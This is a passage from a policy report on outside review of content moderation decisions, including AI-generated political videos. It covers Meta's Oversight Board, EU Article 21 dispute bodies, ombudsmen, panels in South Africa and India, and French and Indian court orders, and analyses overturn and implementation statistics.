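The Board attached seven recommendations, including a separate set of rules for AI content, better detection tools for audio and video, and far more frequent use of the high-risk labels. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, welcomed the decision. Mahsa Alimardani, one of its directors, said Meta's response to the recommendations would decide whether the decision had "any real impact", according to WITNESS.

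### A case that the user ended

On 4 November 2025 a political Facebook page in Hungary posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of the opposition leader Péter Magyar ranting about automated campaign calls. Over the next three weeks 209 users reported it. Meta used software to review one of those reports and left the video up. Meta later told the Board that the clip seemed intended as comedy and would not have merited a label five months before the election.

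Those are reasonable arguments, but the Board never got to answer them. It announced the case in late April 2026, after Magyar's party had won the 12 April election. A panel had begun to deliberate when the person who posted the video deleted it, and the Board ended its review on 12 May (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

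The Haifa video was also gone from Facebook before the Board finished, but Meta had removed it, and the Board still decided the case. This difference lets a user who fears an unfavourable precedent avoid one by deleting the post. The Board could prevent this by keeping a copy of each post it selects and ruling on how Meta handled it, since Meta has already acted by then and whether it acted correctly doesn't depend on the post still being up.

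Despite these two cases, the Board can still be useful for AI content. In another case, it ordered Meta to remove an AI video that bullied a young Muslim campaigner by manipulating her likeness. The ruling could have an immediate effect because the video was still up. But the video was one of a viral series of similar posts across social media, and the binding part of the decision covered only one post on Facebook.

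### Counting the recommendations

The Board's recommendations affect far more content than its rulings on individual posts, but Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. After reviewing an altered video of President Biden, the Board recommended labelling AI content, and Meta began doing so in May 2024. Over 29 days in October 2024, users viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. Users clicked to learn more on only about 6 million of the Facebook items, so it is hard to tell whether people paid attention to the labels.

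The Board says that 74 per cent of its 317 recommendations are implemented, in progress or work that Meta reports it already does. The Board's table of their status as of August 2025 gives a less favourable picture. The last row of the table below combines three of the Board's categories.

| Status, by the Board's assessment | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
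| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, omitted or reframed it | 72 | 23% |

The rows add up to 315, and the favourable ones to 77 per cent, so the headline figure must come from a slightly different count. The larger issue is that "favourable" includes recommendations whose adoption outsiders cannot confirm. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that by the Board's count Meta has adopted roughly 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Outsiders can confirm full or partial adoption of only 107, or 34 per cent. Some of the others may be under way or finished, but readers have to rely on Meta's account of them.

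The Board deserves credit for publishing the categories that make this calculation possible. It also states in advance what would count as success for many recommendations, but Meta does not always use that standard when it marks a recommendation "complete". One recommendation concerned CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts that Meta replaced with the Content Library. The Board would consider it implemented once Meta supplied a list of former users and showed that at least 75 per cent of them had received access to the new tool within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, citing privacy, described its improved application process, and marked the recommendation complete. For a related recommendation, the Board wanted a survey in which 75 per cent of researchers said they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta also marked that recommendation complete, without reporting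 a survey result.

The privacy objection has some merit, but Meta could have published the waiting times without names. Meta also labels these recommendations "implementing in part", acknowledging that it has not done everything the Board asked. It uses "complete" to mean roughly that it will take no further action.

This difference matters when officials ask for takedowns. In several decisions, including the one on a drill music video that the Metropolitan Police had reported, the Board asked Meta to publish how many government requests it receives to remove content under Meta's own rules, and what it does with them. Meta now publishes figures for EU member states and Türkiye, but not for India or Britain, and considers the recommendation complete. After an opinion on COVID-19 misinformation, the Board asked for a breakdown of requests by country and government agency. Meta pointed to its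 existing reports and case studies and closed that recommendation too. The requested figures would have shown outsiders how often officials complain about content without using their legal powers, which is when a conflict of interest is hardest to detect.

Meta now gives users more specific notices when it removes content after a formal government report, and it notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts under local law, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). This helps in such cases because users who know that an official complained can at least look for a lawyer.

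### Rules that Meta changed without asking

Decisions with higher stakes for Meta are better tests of the Board's independence. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful content, allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, for example. He said that earlier efforts had led to "too much censorship", though Meta published no error rates to support this. Meta sometimes consults the Board on major policy changes, but according to Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, it did not do so this time.

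That spring the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and issued 17 recommendations on the overhaul, including better enforcement against bullying and harassment, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). So its members were willing to criticise the person who controls their funding, on a subject he cared about. They could not make him reverse the policy, because people can appeal against decisions about posts but not against rule changes.

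The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, urged the whole Board to resign because Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", as Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports. Ben Wyskida said that "the experiment has failed", according to Fast Company's *What does Meta's Oversight Board even do?* (2025). He spoke for a rival group that campaigners had founded because they believed the official Board would be toothless. A mass resignation would have drawn attention for a week or so, but it would also have ended the only outside process that, in most of the world, can order Meta to restore a post without a lawsuit or a regulator. But the critics are right that the Board's existence lets Meta claim to be supervised, even though it can avoid that supervision whenever the stakes are high.

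Meta did later ask the Board for advice on one part of the overhaul. In November 2025 the Board agreed to consider how Meta should expand Community Notes beyond the United States. These notes are corrections that users write and rate. In March 2026 the Board concluded that they were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers, according to CNET's *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board Over Expanding Community Notes* (2026). By then Meta had already replaced fact-checkers with the notes in the United States.

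Meta's own AI products create a conflict of interest similar to the one Grok creates at X. In the Haifa decision, the Board expressed concern about reports that Meta labelled only some of the output of its own AI tools. It recommended that Meta add invisible watermarks and a record of origin to everything those tools produce, though again it could not require Meta to do so. Nobody within X's structure had the job of raising such concerns.

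It is less clear how the Board would handle a post that Meta removed for criticising Meta. The selection committee could take such a case, and the rules on removing Board members would protect those who decided it. The Board breaks down its appeal figures by platform, region and policy, and bullying and harassment is the largest policy category at 22 per cent. It would help to know how many appeals concern posts about Meta or its executives, and how often Meta's decisions on those posts were wrong.

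### Similar boards for AI companies

The Board's members now argue that AI companies need a similar body. Yoshino and Lemos, both law specialists, made the fullest case for this in July 2026. They want an outside body that controls its own membership and has irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, and members from many parts of the world. It would judge the company by standards the company cannot change for convenience, such as international human rights law, and publish its reasons. Its rulings on specific matters would be binding, and the company would have to respond publicly to its advice.

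They criticise the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because its governing agreement was not public, its trustees served one-year terms and shareholders could override it. They credit the trust with choosing a majority of the company's directors. That power can influence the whole company, and the Oversight Board has never had it over Meta. The Board does hear complaints from users, which the trust does not.

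Suzanne Nossel, another member, has argued that Anthropic's written principles for Claude need an outside body to enforce them. She returned to the subject in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), an essay on oversight of the leading AI companies. On 1 October the Board addressed the companies in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026). *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (Sina Finance, 2026) summarises three of the letter's conditions for an overseer, which should have a diverse membership, should not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

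The members have a stake in this proposal. Their only funder may stop paying after 2028, and Platformer reported that one option under discussion was a separate organisation doing similar work for other platforms. Engadget noted the members' interest in expanding their role and reported that some AI companies had privately signalled they were open to working with the Board. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026), which covered the Board's study of how language models refuse political requests, described the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta. The members' arguments may still be right, and they know from experience how a company answers awkward questions, which few outsiders do. But readers should give more weight to the Board's published tables than to its members' essays when judging how well the Board has worked.

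Some people outside the Board support the general idea. A former OpenAI researcher cited by Engadget named the Board as an example of the independent governance that AI companies lack. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* had earlier used it as a precedent in considering how such bodies could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Critics mostly cite the Board's record, including its slow decisions, the tiny share of appeals it hears and Meta's bypassing it in 2025. An AI company could copy the Board exactly just to appear supervised.

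Applying the Board's approach to chatbots also poses a practical difficulty. The Board works on posts, which are public, stay in one place and have an author who can appeal. A chatbot's answer usually goes to one person, who may not know that anything is missing from it, as when Grok's instructions excluded sources critical of Musk. An order to correct one answer would achieve very little, since the model would produce the next one under the same rules. A board at an AI company would need power over those rules, including system prompts, and the right to run its own tests on the models. Meta's Board, by comparison, has advisory power over rules and can ask questions.

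If several companies paid into one fund, no single company could close the body down by itself, which would answer part of the objection about money. The present Board would need Meta to sign changes to its governing documents before it could work for anyone else. Meta has signed such changes before, when the Board's trust helped to found a body for settling content disputes in Europe. This time the other clients would be Meta's competitors in AI, and the Board's members have learned how Meta's systems work from years of confidential briefings. The Board opened talks in the autumn of 2025, and by April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would agree.

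## Out-of-court dispute bodies and ombudsmen

Appeals Centre Europe, which the Oversight Board's trust helped to found, began taking cases in Dublin in November 2024. It is one of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, which are certified under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act to review platforms' decisions. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The Centre takes any dispute that falls within its published scope and arrives with enough information, whereas the Board picks a few dozen cases a year from half a million appeals.

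### How Article 21 works

Suppose Instagram removes a Belgian woman's AI clip mocking her mayor. Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, she can take the dispute to any certified body, whether or not she has finished Instagram's own appeal process, and she can still sue at any stage. If Instagram leaves the clip up, whoever reported it, possibly the mayor, has the same right.

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which certifies the dispute bodies based there. Under the text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the EU (2022), an applicant must be independent, including financially, of platforms, users and anyone who reports content. It must have relevant expertise, and its members' pay must not depend on who wins. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 59*, extends the independence requirement to the individuals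 who decide disputes and calls for rules on their conflicts of interest. A certificate lasts up to five years, and the coordinator can revoke it sooner.

The platform pays most of the cost. A body may charge it a reasonable fee, no higher than the body's own costs, while users pay little or nothing. If the woman wins, Instagram also refunds her expenses. If she loses, she owes Instagram nothing unless she clearly acted in bad faith. In practice, all eleven bodies are free to users, and platforms pay whatever the outcome.

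The body then needs to see the post, which the platform may have deleted. Appeals Centre Europe gives platforms 30 days to send it. If the post is still online, the Centre can use the user's link instead. If it can't get the post either way, it may issue a default decision in the user's favor. When it has the post, it checks whether the platform followed its own policies.

The body has 90 days to rule, or 180 for very complex disputes, and the platform does not have to follow the ruling. Both sides only have to "engage, in good faith". A platform can decline to take part if a dispute about the same post on the same grounds has already been resolved. The law firm Freshfields notes that it is still largely unclear what else good faith requires. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026), the Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, says he thinks platforms should at least consider each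 ruling and say whether they carried it out.

### Ten thousand decisions, most of them by default

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its scope. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) gives the outcomes of about 10,200 decisions, which took 65 days on average. Staff saw the content in only about 2,900 of these cases, upholding the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturning it 1,714 times. The other 7,378 were default decisions, made without seeing the content.

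The overturn rate depends on what one does with the defaults.

| Method of counting | Decisions against the platform | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only cases in which the Centre saw the content | 1,714 of 2,907 | 59% |
| All cases, with defaults counted as overturned | 9,092 of 10,285 | 88% |
| All cases, counting only errors the Centre confirmed | 1,714 of 10,285 | 17% |

A default decision doesn't show whether the platform was wrong, so the second figure doesn't measure moderators' mistakes. The third assumes the platform was right every time it failed to send the post, which is also implausible. The Centre leads with the 59 per cent, but the cases it could review were not typical of the rest. Most defaults concerned suspended accounts, and Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

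Where the Centre reviewed content, it overturned 35 per cent of account suspensions, 52 per cent of removals and 63 per cent of decisions to leave something up. Its published totals imply that the defaults included around 5,100 account suspensions, 1,200 removals and 1,100 posts left up. If the platforms were wrong in those cases as often as in reviewed cases of the same kind, the corrected overall rate is roughly 47 per cent. The estimate for accounts rests on fewer than 150 reviewed cases, and platforms might be slowest to send posts in cases they expect to lose, so the true figure could be a good deal higher.

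The same problem affects comparisons over time. In its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025), Appeals Centre Europe said it had overturned 77 per cent of 1,565 decisions. Without the defaults, the rate was about 52 per cent. Between the two overlapping periods, the rate rose from 52 to 59 per cent among reviewed cases and from 77 to 88 per cent among all decisions. The second rise was mainly due to defaults, which grew from about half of all decisions to 72 per cent.

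The Centre reported that its average time per dispute had fallen from 115 days to 19 by August 2025. But it seems to have counted only disputes it had decided by the end of August, so any it counted that arrived that month took at most 31 days. The average for the year to March 2026, which shares five months with the earlier period, was 65 days.

Platforms give several reasons for not sending content. Some say they cannot find it, although the Centre says users have supplied the details the platforms agreed they would need. YouTube objected in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube has begun sending posts, so the objection was probably not just an excuse. Still, a platform faces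 little consequence for staying silent, because the default decision meant to penalise it isn't binding and can be ignored as easily as a reasoned one.

In one case the Centre did review, International Media Support, a non-profit that supports journalism, complained in March 2026 about a TikTok video of a newsreader discussing Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. Somebody had added a false voiceover and used AI to match the newsreader's lips to it. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI content because it used a trusted news source to mislead people. By mid-April TikTok had not removed the video.

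This was an easy case because the manipulation was obvious. The Centre sorts its disputes by platform and policy, so the number of others that involved AI is unclear. It has been less ready to intervene over misinformation in general, overturning 96 of 310 decisions to leave such posts up. *Brave New World* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by academics who advise the Berlin dispute body User Rights, calls such bodies "likely ill-suited" to judging harmful misinformation and suggests that they work with fact-checkers.

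### What platforms do with the rulings

User Rights collects better information than the Centre on what happens after a ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, a review by Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026), gives User Rights' figures for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so none is a detached observer.

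User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 per cent of the proceedings it concluded. As at the Centre, missing content inflates this figure. In disputes over restricted posts where the platform should have supplied the content, 66 per cent of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. When User Rights reviewed the legal substance of a case, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1 per cent of the time. It turned away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received without considering the merits.

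Its other measure is how often the post or account ended up as User Rights thought it should. The figure was 64.9 per cent overall, close to 90 per cent at TikTok and around 13 per cent at Meta. This is often called an implementation rate, but it covers more than the rulings a platform carried out. It also includes cases in which the platform gave way early, and cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing needed to change. Users care more about getting what they asked for, which happened in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent across Meta's platforms.

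Some of the gap may come from the mix of disputes, since account suspensions seem harder for everyone to review. But a difference of this size probably also reflects company policy. Meta has to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, but apparently does not consider itself obliged to follow a body that can only recommend. TikTok's record at User Rights is not conclusive in its favour either, given what happened to the newsreader video. The Centre decided more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups, and knows of only a handful in which platforms carried out its decisions.

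Regulators have some leverage because the Act lists carrying out these rulings among the ways a very large platform can reduce the risks its service creates. A company that ignores the rulings has to find another way to show it is managing those risks. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* examines the system's difficulties and possible remedies. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the Commission also asked the public for evidence on how the Act is working, including its dispute bodies.

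### Who complains and who pays

Like platforms' own reversal rates, these figures cover only decisions that people contested. The Centre's 24,000 disputes amount to roughly three for every 10,000 of the internal appeals that Pingen counts in a year, and the people who persist that far probably include a high share with good cases. Organisations also choose which cases to submit. The three groups with more than 1,000 disputes were partly building datasets to show that platforms neglect hate speech, so they would naturally send clear examples. The Centre's finding that platforms wrongly left up 70 per cent of the reported hate speech it reviewed is therefore weak evidence about hate speech on the platforms generally. The same applies to its finding of breaches in 86 per cent of more than 1,000 scam cases, reported in EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases*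 (2026).

A more serious objection is that the bodies have a financial stake in their decisions. Daniel Holznagel raised it in Verfassungsblog's *A Self-Regulatory Race to the Bottom through Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (2022), when the Act was still a draft. Dispute bodies depend on fees, and only users can bring cases and choose the body, so a body with a reputation for siding with users will attract more cases and more fees. Because users risk almost nothing, Holznagel compared the arrangement to roulette with free chips and real winnings. Wimmers also criticised the draft in *The Out-of-court dispute settlement mechanism in the Digital Services Act*.

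The Act deals with this conflict of interest only partly. It bars members' pay from depending on the outcome, but the organisation's income can depend on how many cases it attracts. The cap on fees prevents large profits on each case, but the body still needs enough cases to cover its costs. Sullivan and colleagues argue that fees meant to improve quality now reward quantity. Sullivan has led an association of technology companies, whose members pay those fees, but the empirical study he and his co-authors ask for would be useful regardless.

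So far, Appeals Centre Europe doesn't seem to simply give users what they want. It rejected 41 per cent of the complaints it could examine, and 65 per cent of those about suspended accounts, the most common kind. It also favoured complainants whether they wanted posts restored or removed. Holznagel foresaw that some bodies might specialise in strict enforcement, but he expected uploaders to bring the overwhelming majority of cases, with trolls and conspiracy theorists prominent among them. In fact, 39 per cent of the Centre's eligible disputes came from people who wanted something taken down, and 16 per cent from people who wanted a post put back. Most of the rest concerned accounts.

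None of this rules out a moderate bias, because a body that slightly favors users and a fair body that receives mostly strong complaints would produce similar figures. Regulators could test for bias by sending the same few hundred disputes, including some that the platform's own staff consider clear, to two or three bodies and comparing the decisions. If one body found for users far more often than the others, its coordinator would have reason to review its certification.

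Complainants have doubts as well. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports people abused online, tested the reporting, appeal and dispute procedures between April 2024 and July 2025 and found "serious deficiencies" in them. HateAid itself reports content to platforms, so it also has a stake, though one opposite to Sullivan's.

### When the complaint comes from the police or a ministry

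Dispute bodies were designed to check platforms. They can also check an official who complained about a post, depending on how the official made the complaint.

| What the official did | Who decided about the post | What a dispute body can review |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the post under the platform's own rules | The platform | Whether the platform applied its rules correctly |
| Sent a notice saying the post is illegal | The platform | Whether the post is illegal, if the body handles such cases |
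| Issued a binding order | The authority | Probably nothing, because the platform only obeyed |

Dispute bodies are most useful when the police informally ask a platform to remove a post, since the user may have no official act to challenge in court. A dispute body can consider whether the post broke the platform's rules, and it need not defer to the police. But the user may not know that the police were involved. Platforms must give a reason for each removal and say whether it followed a notice, but they name the sender only where strictly necessary.

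Notices of illegality carry less weight in the EU than in India. A notice exposes a platform to liability if a diligent company could see that the post was illegal without a detailed legal examination. Platforms must deal first with notices from organisations that have trusted flagger status. The Bundesnetzagentur, which certifies trusted flaggers in Germany, says this status creates no presumption that a notice is correct and no duty to remove anything. But trusted flaggers have to be independent only of platforms, not of governments, and the Act's preamble mentions police units as possible candidates.

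Dispute bodies differ in which of these cases they take. Appeals Centre Europe excludes illegal content and impersonation, so it could not help a satirist whose clip Instagram removed for impersonating a minister. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, covers illegal content, including deepfakes. User Rights also decides whether content is illegal under German, Italian and EU law.

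A user who wants to challenge a binding order needs to go to court, because her dispute is with the authority that issued it. Platforms don't have to give her the usual statement of reasons for such orders, but another article of the Act requires them to tell her about the order.

Even in the first two situations, a dispute body hears only from the user and the platform. It cannot make the police explain why they wanted the post removed or provide evidence of the supposed threat of violence. If it ruled that the post should return, the platform would have to choose between a ruling it may ignore and a request from a police force it deals with every week. 65 days is also far too long during an election. The fake bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal appeared three days before Ireland voted.

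Under Article 21, "entities" that have reported a post can also complain, so a police force whose report a platform has rejected could take the dispute to an outside body that is legally required to be independent of the force. This is close to the arrangement that the evidence on bias supports, in which the institution argues its case as hard as it likes and someone else decides. Independence is less certain when a state sets up its own dispute body, as the Act allows and Hungary has done. The coordinator should refuse to certify a body that answers to a ministry which reports posts, but the coordinator is part of the same state. A user who doubted its judgement could choose a body in another country.

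### Ombudsmen

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about an organization from outside it and usually recommends a remedy. Many countries have one for public services generally or for a particular service such as the police. Like a dispute body, an ombudsman is free to use and mostly cannot force anyone to follow the recommendations. A dispute body looks at the post and the platform's rules, while an ombudsman looks at how a public body behaved and can normally ask for its files.

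The Indian journalist Sachin Gupta said that police inspectors had sent notices to X about his posts without their senior officers knowing. A dispute body could only have decided whether the posts broke X's rules. An ombudsman with access to police records could find out who sent the notices, who approved them and what the inspectors thought was illegal. It could also take a random sample of 100 notices from one police force and count how many were about criticism of that force. No user could do this, and platforms have little reason to.

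Ombudsmen are slow and cannot restore a post. They also usually act after somebody complains, so the user has to know that officials were behind a removal. An ombudsman is therefore much better suited to investigating whether a police force habitually abuses its removal notices than to deciding quickly whether a single video should be online.

#### Evidence from complaints against police officers

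Researchers have done little to measure how outside review changes official decisions about content. The nearest comparison is complaints against police officers, where the institution being criticized has also traditionally investigated the criticism and decided whether it is justified.

*Citizen Complaints Against the Police* (2016), by William Terrill and Jason Ingram, examined complaints in eight American cities. Police departments were more likely to uphold an allegation where people from outside the department reviewed the internal investigators' findings. This would be expected if investigators tend to give colleagues the benefit of the doubt, but do so less when an outsider will read the file.

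The study is limited as evidence that outside review causes more complaints to be upheld. It covers only eight cities, and a city that creates outside review may already have a police chief who takes complaints seriously, or residents who document their complaints better. As with the dispute bodies' overturn rates, a higher rate of upheld complaints isn't necessarily more accurate, because outside reviewers could be too hard on officers.

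Some places have gone further than reviewing internal findings. In Northern Ireland, the Police Ombudsman's own staff investigate the public's complaints about police conduct, so the force doesn't investigate itself. Under a similar system for AI content, an outsider would gather the evidence on a disputed clip as well as judge it. This would cost more and would mainly help where the force's records are the only proof, as with the arrest clip at Merlimau.

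Applying these findings to AI content is an inference that calls for caution. A complaint about rough handling concerns one officer, whose colleagues may protect him, whereas a takedown concerns an outsider's criticism of the whole force. This might produce a stronger bias or, since no individual's career is at risk, a weaker one. Reviewers of police conduct also work from witness statements over several months, while a disputed post may matter for only a few days. However, a post is easier to judge from a file than a physical confrontation, because the reviewer can see exactly what the police saw if someone kept a copy. On balance, the police evidence modestly supports the idea that outside review changes what institutions conclude about their critics, but it doesn't show how large the change would be for AI content.

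### Panels in South Africa and India

South Africa and India have both used panels to assess complaints about online content, but the panels' ties to the state differ greatly. In South Africa, people can report suspected disinformation, including during elections, to Real411, a service run by the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa. Panels of outside reviewers assess each report. The Electoral Commission supports the service, but its officials don't decide whether a post is false or harmful.

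The arrangement works well for false voting information, since the commission can supply the facts and a reviewer can check them in minutes. Criticism of the commission is harder to assess impartially. The commission's officials don't sit on the panel, so they are further removed from the decision than the cyber police were in the Kerala journalists' case. But the reviewers still work for a service that the commission supports, and they might hesitate to side with the commission's outspoken critics. Real411 can refer a post to a platform or publish its findings, but like the European dispute bodies, it cannot force a platform to act. This limits both the harm of a biased assessment and the benefit of a fair one.

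In India, by contrast, the government created the appeal bodies, and platforms must comply with their decisions. It set up three Grievance Appellate Committees in 2023 under the 2021 rules that the Kerala police later cited in their notice. A user who is unhappy with how a platform handled a complaint can appeal within 30 days. The committees aim to decide within another 30 days, which is faster than Appeals Centre Europe has managed.

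The central government appoints every member, however, and each committee's chair is a serving official. This hardly matters to a user whose dispute is only with a platform, such as one locked out of a hacked account, and a binding answer within a month is more than European users can count on. It becomes a problem when the post concerns the government. The first committee's chair came from the home ministry's cybercrime centre, which also runs the Sahyog portal. If a satirist's video about that ministry were taken down after a notice through the portal, the satirist would have to appeal to a panel led by an official of the same centre, if the committee accepted the case at all.

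## Court orders

Courts are the obvious outsiders to decide about content that concerns an institution. A satirist who distrusts a committee led by a home ministry official, for example, can go to a judge, who doesn't work for the ministry. But platforms and the public tend to give a court order the same respect whether the judge signed it after a public hearing with lawyers on both sides or after reading only a short application from the complainant.

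If a judge must give approval before a post is removed, the post stays up in the meantime, and the delay harms the victim if the post is a forgery. If a judge reviews the removal only afterward, the delay harms the speaker. The journalist N. Madhavan Kutty, for example, waited about eight months for the Kerala High Court to restore his Facebook account.

It also matters whether the speaker takes part, because often only they have the original recording or can explain what a clip was mocking. But finding the speaker takes time, and many people who post fakes use false names, so judges sometimes decide *ex parte*, with only one side present.

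| Kind of decision | What it protects | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal, speaker heard | Lawful posts, and the accuracy of the ruling | A French minister's tweet, 2019 | 7 days from the summons |
| Before removal, speaker absent | Victims of a fake that is spreading, with some outside check | An AI video of India's Prime Minister, 2025 | 2 days from the petition |
| After removal, speaker heard | Complainants during the wait, and speakers only at the end | An Australian regulator's notice, 2025 | About 15 months |

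### France's 48-hour procedure

In December 2018 France created an urgent court procedure against false information during national and European election campaigns. A prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with an interest can ask a Paris court to stop a false claim from spreading, and the court has 48 hours to rule. The claim must be obviously false, pose an obvious risk of distorting the vote, and have been spread deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial means, such as bots or paid promotion. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations.

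Only one case had reached the court by July 2026, according to the French government's *Étude d'impact* (2026), published with a new bill. It began on 1 May 2019, when the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, assaulted its staff and wounded a police officer. Press reports suggested that demonstrators had entered the grounds, some to escape tear gas. A member of the European Parliament and a left-wing senator asked the court to order Twitter to block the tweet (Blocman, 2019, *First urgent application to block dissemination of a tweet*).

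The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris' *Jugement rendu le 17 mai 2019* (2019) shows that Castaner joined the case as the tweet's author and opposed the request. The judges accepted that nobody had attacked the intensive care unit or injured the medical staff. They still refused to order the tweet's removal because the minister had exaggerated a real event, nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread the tweet, and the press had challenged it so quickly that voters could make up their own minds.

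The two politicians had chosen a poor test case, since a minister posting from his own account doesn't need bots. But the case shows that critics can use the procedure against a minister, whereas only officials can send notices under the Indian system. It also shows a problem with the third reason. A false claim important enough to take to court will usually have been rebutted publicly already, so a judge who follows this reasoning strictly would seldom order a removal.

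The 48-hour limit is also not strict. The politicians served their summons on 10 May, and the judges heard the case on 16 May and ruled the next day. If the limit ran from the summons, the court ruled five days late. According to *Fake News* (2019), a guide by the law firm Seban & Associés, the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

#### Why almost nobody uses it

French officials detected 25 attempts at foreign digital interference during the 2024 European and parliamentary elections, when the procedure was available, but nobody went to court over any of them. Some of those attempts may not have met the law's conditions. The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the government on bills, warned in 2018 that claimants would struggle to prove that information was false and that false claims spread faster than judges can act. It said in its *Avis sur un projet de loi* (2026) that the lack of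 cases since then supported those doubts.

The French government nevertheless wants to extend the procedure. Its *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026) would apply it to local elections and create a similar one for use at any time. Under the new procedure, a judge could act against obviously false claims that seriously and imminently threaten, for example, national security or the regular functioning of institutions. The Conseil d'Etat proposed the ground of "regular functioning of institutions", and it sees an advantage in letting institutions under attack cite a quick ruling in public debate. Such a ruling would carry more weight than their own denial. But an institution could also mistake an attack on its image for an attack on its work more easily on this ground than on the others.

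The bill includes a useful safeguard that would let anyone with an interest, including a publisher the judge did not hear, ask the judge to change or withdraw the order. The government's study is less reassuring because it lists an increase in court-ordered removals as the goal, so correctly refusing bad requests would not count as success.

French politicians disagree about how much to rely on judges. In July 2026 the French Senate published a report recommending greater use of the urgent procedure and more staff for the media regulator (Sénat, 2026). By October, senators examining the bill thought it did not go far enough, according to David (2026) in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*. Later that month the Senate adopted a government amendment to let an administrative authority block posts that call for violence or looting.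 Left-wing senators reacted angrily, according to Clavier (2026) in *Dérive autoritaire*. The government has a stronger case for acting quickly against calls for looting than against falsehoods, because they are easier to identify. Still, the amendment gives the first decision to officials instead of a judge.

### What French judges decide, and how fast

The same impact study has figures on ordinary court requests to block, remove or delist online content. These figures are the best available count of judges' work on takedowns.

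| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings on a request | 235 | 313 | 207 | 141 |
| Granted in full | 141 | 128 | 81 | 60 |
| Granted in part | 24 | 120 | 78 | 31 |
| Refused | 70 | 65 | 48 | 50 |
| Average time in months | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

Over the four years, judges refused 26 per cent of the requests they ruled on and granted another 28 per cent only in part. Presumably most of these claimants expected to win, since they had gone to court. A platform facing a legal deadline would probably have removed much of what the judges left up. The average wait rose from about nine days to nearly two months while the number of rulings fell, so a growing caseload of this kind doesn't explain the delay.

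Claimants filed 1,056 requests between 2019 and 2024, but appeal courts received only 67 cases. Between 2020 and 2024 the appeal judges ruled on 37 of these and overturned 22 first rulings (59 per cent), 12 completely and ten in part. Like the platforms' reversal figures, this rate covers only contested decisions. In 2024 an appeal that reached a ruling took nearly ten months on average. Elsewhere the study gives seven months as the average length of removal cases, which fits its appeal figures much better than its figures for first rulings.

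The ministry's categories do not show how often the claimant was a public body, how often the speaker took part, or how many posts were AI content. Court clerks could record all three when a case is filed or closed. Without this information, readers can learn a good deal about speed from the French figures but very little about conflicts of interest.

### Orders in the speaker's absence

In September 2025, two months before an election in the Indian state of Bihar, the state branch of the opposition Congress party posted a 36-second AI video in which a character resembling Prime Minister Narendra Modi dreams of his late mother, who scolds him for using her name in politics. Kumar (2025) reports in *Remove AI-generated video of PM, his mother* that the clip carried the words "AI GENERATED". Panchbhai reports in *Patna HC Directs Facebook, X, YouTube to Take Down AI-Generated Video* that an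 advocate, Vivekanand Singh, petitioned the Patna High Court on 15 September, and that two days later the court ordered Congress to remove the video and told Meta, Google and X to stop distributing it.

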